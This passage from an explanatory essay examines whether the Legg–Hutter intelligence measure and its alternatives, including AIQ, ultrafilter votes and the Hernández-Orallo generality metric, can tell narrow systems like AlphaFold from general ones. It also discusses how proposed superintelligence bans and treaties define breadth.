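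The tester can also choose which environments vote. Alexander gives the example of a list of chess programs, each with one environment where the agent plays white and one where it plays black. The vote then compares skill at chess. If the list instead contained protein tests, and AlphaFold earned more than the learner in every one, AlphaFold would win under every ultrafilter.

Alexander regards the ultrafilter as a catch-all parameter for the many choices involved in any comparison of intelligence. This parameter is unusually awkward because mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one. Researchers can use the method to prove general theorems about agents, but not to find out whether AlphaFold ranks above the learner when each wins infinitely many votes.

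| Method | Does the specialist gain? | Does it beat the table learner? | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kt and speed priors | No, it loses weight | No | The type of computer and the charge for time |
| Complexity given background knowledge | Yes, if the background covers its domain | Only if the background has few simple games | The background |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | Yes, where its domain is common | Yes, in a protein laboratory | The likely environments and goals |
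| The same, divided by computation | Only against costlier systems | No | How to charge for effort |
| Tasks of human interest | Yes, if simplicity no longer sets the weights | Depends on the mix of tasks | What counts as a task, and its value |
| Anytime test | No | No | The class of environments |
| Equal weight for each difficulty level | Hardly | Depends on the tolerance | The tolerance and the weight of each level |
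| Hibbard's hierarchy | No | Probably a tie at the bottom | How to compare growth rates |
| Ultrafilter vote | It can | Under some ultrafilters | The voters and the ultrafilter |

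## Does a low score show that a system is narrow?

Legg and Hutter explain Deep Blue's low score by calling it "too inflexible and narrow" to have general intelligence. But a low score alone doesn't show that a system is narrow, because many other things also produce low scores. Researchers who classify AI systems in practice assess skill and breadth separately.

### Why does the label matter?

Whether a powerful AI system counts as narrow could soon decide whether it is legal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, the ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so.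 It would also cover a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

The summary doesn't define narrow AI or exempt it by name. AlphaFold would escape the ban because it works in only one domain and can't plan. The words about breadth are essential. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, shortens the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under that wording, a prosecutor could argue that AlphaFold is illegal, since nobody can work out a protein's shape from its sequence as well as AlphaFold does. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, according to the same report.

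The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, has drafted a treaty that would instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. The limit would treat a protein model and a chatbot alike if their training took the same amount of computing. However, the treaty's monitoring body could authorize some specialized training runs, such as those "for narrow safety or medical purposes" (MIRI, 2026, *Summary*). "Narrow" here describes the purpose of the training, and a model trained for a narrow purpose may still turn out to have broad abilities.

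Neither proposal uses an intelligence score. A regulator who wanted a single number could set a threshold on AIQ, the practical test, and restrict every system above it. This rule would permit AlphaFold, as intended, but it would also restrict some systems that should be permitted and permit some that should be restricted.

### What else gets a low score?

Legg and Hutter say that an agent that acts at random scores low for a different reason, which is that it is unintelligent. The score doesn't show which reason applies.

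Suppose a tester receives three sealed boxes containing frozen AlphaFold, a random agent and a program that always outputs 0. All three have an expected AIQ of zero because none of them reacts to rewards. The tester can't tell from the results which box contains AlphaFold, and testing them on more sampled programs won't help. If 10 out of every 100 boxes contain a superb specialist and the rest contain useless systems that also ignore rewards, a box that scores zero still has a 10% chance of containing a specialist.

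On a reference machine without the symmetry, the scores would differ mainly because of default responses, so the program that always outputs 0 could score higher than AlphaFold.

A low score doesn't show that a system is narrow either. A language model that can translate, write code and explain tax law also scores zero on a symmetric machine if its wrapper doesn't pass it the rewards.

Humans are a less artificial example. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones. They call the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the sense organs. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, and say this is hard to know without experiments. In the small experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, university researchers and Q-learning did about equally well.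 A threshold that classed Q-learning as narrow might therefore class people as narrow too.

An agent with a low score probably did not exploit the rewards in many simple environments, because its score would be higher if it had. But when people call AlphaFold "narrow", they mean both that it lacks breadth and that it is good at something. A low score can provide some evidence of the lack of breadth, but evidence of the skill has to come from another source, such as CASP.

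### What can a high score leave out?

Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a high score must do well in most simple and moderately complex environments. They conclude that such an agent would be a powerful and flexible technology with many potential uses.

The idea that a low score shows a system is narrow is hard to reconcile with the agents that do well on AIQ. Even Freq scored above 20 points, so a 20-point threshold would restrict Freq and permit AlphaFold. MC-AIXI is a much better learner, but in the test it mastered only a collection of small games, and it couldn't answer email or predict a protein's structure.

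A score near the theoretical maximum is far harder to reach, but a system with such a score can still have large gaps in its abilities. For example, AIXI could be modified to send nonsense forever once it has read the 50 amino acids of the small test protein and the end marker. The change matters only in environments that begin with exactly that sequence. Storing the sequence takes about 220 bits, and the C code to send it takes at least another 200, so these environments have a combined weight of roughly 10^(−126). The modified AIXI fails the protein test completely, yet its score matches the original's to about a hundred decimal places. Repeating the change for a million different proteins would still not affect the first hundred decimal places.

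In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with a lot of knowledge about it. He writes that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. It would know nothing about roads or pedestrians at first and would have to learn about them on the way. Google's self-driving system would be the better driver, even though AIXI would beat it in environments unrelated to driving.

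The score also doesn't measure how dangerous a specialist is. Suppose a company trains two models on the same measurements of how toxic various molecules are. One looks for the safest molecules and the other for the most poisonous. The tests for the two models use the same data and differ only in whether low or high toxicity earns the reward, so they have nearly the same complexity and both get a tiny weight. Replacing the first model with the second would give the company a very different safety problem but barely change the score.

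A definition based on danger seems better suited to this case, but two such definitions would probably still exclude the poison model. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of another draft treaty, doesn't mention breadth in its definition of superintelligence. It covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Sanders and Casar's condition about disempowering humanity is similar. Both definitions concern what the AI could plan and carry out itself, whereas the poison model only returns a list of molecules and a person would have to do the rest. To cover the model, a rule would have to name the dangerous ability.

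### How do researchers classify AlphaFold?

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, published a widely used classification called "levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) that does not use a single score. It defines AGI by how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them compared with people. Its table has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. AlphaFold is in the narrow column at the superhuman level, which is the highest.

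Legg helped create both a measure that gives AlphaFold almost no credit for its specialty and a table that gives it the top rating for performance. These are consistent because the measure combines skill and breadth into one number, while the table rates them separately. To place AlphaFold in the table, one only needs to know that it does one kind of task and does it better than people can, which doesn't require summing over all computable environments or choosing a reference machine.

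However, the table is coarse. It has only two columns for breadth, so someone has to decide how many abilities a system needs to move from one to the other. Its performance levels also compare systems with people, which is awkward for predicting protein structures because the main alternative was laboratory experiments, not human prediction.

In the 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be superhuman "across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest". This wording alone excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. They use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, a level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent".

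Genewein and colleagues set a very high standard for superintelligence. A superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and perhaps ten times faster. AlphaFold arguably meets this standard for predicting protein structures from sequences, a problem that researchers had worked on for decades. It isn't a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to meet the standard for almost every other problem too.

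Genewein and colleagues take from the Legg–Hutter score the idea that intelligence is a continuum. They see no need for exact thresholds between human-level AI and superintelligence, but they do want a significant difference in score between the two. It isn't obvious that the literal score would provide one. If an ordinary person already does well in most of the simple environments, a superintelligence can gain little there. Its main advantages would be in science, engineering and other complex domains, where a huge improvement in skill may hardly change the score.

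They also expect AI systems to have uneven abilities, and think the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Superhuman performance at some tasks therefore doesn't show that a system is narrow, and neither does a low score.

The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A company could likewise connect a thousand specialists to a program that sends each request to the right one. Its customers would be using a broad system made of narrow parts. The agent that combined AlphaFold with the table learner was a small example. A law about narrow AI would have to specify whether it applies to the parts or the whole.

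### Can generality be measured on its own?

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed replacing the single score with two numbers, one for how capable an agent is and one for how general it is. They start with tasks sorted by difficulty and plot a curve showing the share the agent solves at each level.

*Capability* is the area under this curve. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing beyond has a capability of 6.

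*Generality* depends on the curve's shape. They call an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level and none above it, however low that level is. Its curve is a single step down. To measure how far an agent is from this ideal, they calculate its *spread*:

**spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved tasks − capability))**

Here the average counts every level of difficulty equally. Generality is 1 divided by the spread. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 6, the average difficulty of the solved tasks is 3, so the part in the inner brackets is 6 − 6 = 0. The spread is therefore zero, and the generality is infinite.

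Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A specialist solves 5% of the tasks at every level, because one task in twenty belongs to its domain and it solves all of those. Its capability is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The tasks it solves have an average difficulty of 5, so its spread is √(0.5 × (10 − 0.5)), or about 2.18. A weak generalist solves everything up to difficulty 0.5 and nothing harder. Its capability is also 0.5, but the tasks it solves have an average difficulty of 0.25, so its spread is √(0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5)) = 0.

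| Agent | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generalist | All up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Specialist | 5% at every level | 0.5 | 2.18 |
| Expert in hard tasks only | All from 9.5 to 10 | 0.5 | 3.08 |
| Uneven generalist | All up to 3, then half up to 7 | 5 | 2 |

The first three agents have the same capability and very different spreads. The last, the uneven generalist, is more like a current language model, which handles most easy tasks and has gaps among the harder ones. Its spread is close to the specialist's, but its capability is ten times as high. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues therefore also use a normalized version of generality that takes capability into account. It runs from −1, for an agent that solves only the hardest tasks, to 1, for a perfect step. An agent with the same success rate at every level, like the specialist in the table, gets 0. The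 uneven generalist gets more than 0 because its spread is smaller than 5, which is the spread of an agent with the same capability of 5 and a constant success rate.

These numbers avoid some but not all of the problems with Υ. A program that guesses answers and is right 5% of the time at every level has the same curve as the specialist, because the curve records how many tasks an agent solves, not which ones. A tester could tell the two apart by repeating the test. The specialist would solve the same tasks again, while the guesser would mostly solve different ones.

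High generality doesn't make an agent capable either. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 0.01 and no harder ones is perfectly general but nearly useless.

### What did the generality metric find?

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the metric on letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters or fills in a missing one. They used 35 items and measured difficulty by Levin's Kt, which combines program length and running time. The results came from 48 people and 12 computer programs.

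Some of the programs gave the same letter every time. They had very low capability, and nearly all had low generality. The one that always answered "a" looked more general, but only because "a" was the right answer to a few easy problems. Two other programs looked for arithmetic progressions and did very well, with capabilities between 11 and 12, but were still less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fit their kind of pattern but failed on simple series that didn't.

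A low Legg–Hutter score doesn't show whether a system is incapable or specialized. The constant programs and the arithmetic programs were both less general than most people, but their capabilities differed greatly, since the constant programs were incapable and the arithmetic programs were specialized.

The people had an average normalized generality of 0.45, and the more capable ones tended to be more general (a correlation of 0.36). High ability therefore does not necessarily come with specialization, at least on this test.

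The researchers also compared people and macaque monkeys with six neural networks at recognizing objects in distorted pictures. Only people and monkeys were consistently good at the easiest pictures. People were both the most capable and the most general group.

### How much depends on the difficulty scale?

The metric needs a difficulty rating for every task, and different difficulty scales can give different results. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues showed this with 419 computer programs that sort iris flowers into three species. One scale rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On that scale, a neural network was the most capable program and a kind of decision tree was the most general. Another scale rated the same flowers by how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify each one. On that scale, a linear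 method was the most capable and a support vector machine was the most general.

Rescaling difficulty can also change a ranking. The specialist and the weak generalist in the table both have a capability of 0.5. Squaring every difficulty makes the scale run from 0 to 100. The specialist still solves 5% of tasks at every level, so its capability rises to 5. The generalist now solves tasks only up to difficulty 0.25, so its capability falls to 0.25, a twentieth of the specialist's. Taking the square root of every difficulty instead makes the scale end at about 3.16, and the generalist then leads by 0.71 to 0.16.

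Stretching the scale doesn't change which of the two systems is perfectly general. The weak generalist solves every task up to some point and none after it, so its spread stays at zero on any scale that keeps the tasks in the same order, while the specialist's spread stays above zero. Generality is therefore the more robust of the two numbers in this example, although a scale that reordered the tasks could change it too.

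How general a system looks also depends on the choice of tasks. On a test of only protein structures, AlphaFold might well look very general, because it would solve nearly all the easy proteins and fail mainly on the hard ones. It looks specialized only when the test includes tasks from other domains. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues analyzed a test like the one with Good and Evil and found that the machines were more general than the people on those items, but few people would conclude from this that Q-learning has broader abilities than a university researcher.

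The metric therefore still requires choices, but it replaces the reference machine with a list of tasks and a difficulty scale, which are easier to inspect and argue about.

### Should a generalist rank above a specialist?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, dispute the assumption so far that a measure of intelligence should reward breadth. They argue that humans aren't general either and only seem so because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, probably the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computer programs beat him easily.

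Their main argument is that resources are limited, so a system that devotes all its capacity to one task can usually do that task better than one that divides it among many. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. AlphaFold is their main example. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task, unless it contained specialized parts.

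They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which they summarize as meaning that no single algorithm works best for every problem. This is a reasonable objection to universal competence as an engineering goal, but a weaker one to Υ as a measure, because a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top of it. The theorem in its usual form also treats all problems as equally likely, whereas Υ gives simpler ones more weight. With that kind of weighting, general learners can beat random play on average, as the AIQ experiments showed.

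Goldfeder and colleagues also report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Both say the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Part of the disagreement arises because one side is describing an idealized brain and the other an actual one. The dispute doesn't affect frozen AlphaFold, which couldn't learn a second task even with unlimited time.

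Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as an alternative goal to AGI, and would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. Frozen AlphaFold, their model example of specialization, would come last on that measure because it learns no new skills. It would do no better than on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their example and their measure no longer conflict if the credit for AlphaFold goes to the people and training methods that produced it, instead of the finished model. A laboratory that could build an AlphaFold for every important problem would be highly adaptable, even if each of its products was frozen.

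Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues also start from limited resources but reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose an animal is equally likely to face three situations, A, B and C, which are equally rewarding. A and B are easy and C is hard. An animal with limited brainpower will do better if it can handle A and B than if it can handle only C. Easy tasks take less brainpower, so the best use of a limited amount is to cover as many of them as possible, which leads to generality.

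The two arguments differ in what they assume about the tasks. A limited budget favors the generalist if all tasks are about equally common and valuable, and the specialist if a few hard tasks are worth far more than the rest. Accurate protein structures are valuable enough to justify a system that only predicts them, but a household robot is more useful if it can do twenty easy chores than one difficult chore perfectly.

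Breadth also matters for a reason that has little to do with efficiency. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that some profound issues arise only when machines are general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". A system that could replace people in most jobs would change who holds power, whereas a better structure model changes biology. This gives lawmakers a reason to treat breadth separately, even if specialists are more useful.

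Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they think there are too many kinds of goals and environments for anyone to weight them all without being arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally plausible model would give it a very different number. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make.

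Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view fits the fact that changing the reference machine can reverse the order of AlphaFold and the table learner. They deny that there's a sharp line between narrow and general systems, but they accept that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A comparison can be reliable without an agreed scale if nearly every reasonable scale gives the same result, and AlphaFold is clearly narrower than a biologist in this sense.

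*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces such disagreements to two views of what intelligence is. *Realists* think it is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. The paper classes Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because adding up weighted rewards assumes that success in one environment can be compared with success in another. *Pluralists* think there are many separate capacities, each suited to its own surroundings. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked, which works well on open ground but would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. To a pluralist, it makes no sense to ask whether the ant is more intelligent than an animal that navigates by landmarks.

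For a pluralist, AlphaFold's low score is no more informative than the ant's failure in the forest. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and it becomes more useful to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is.

A ban has to draw a line between narrow and broad systems, even if no natural one exists. AlphaFold is easy to classify under Sanders and Casar's wording. A model that predicts protein structures, designs drugs, plans laboratory experiments and writes up the results would be much harder. It works only in biology, but each of those jobs could count as a separate domain. A court would have to decide how many domains make a "broad range", and a Legg–Hutter score wouldn't help it count them.
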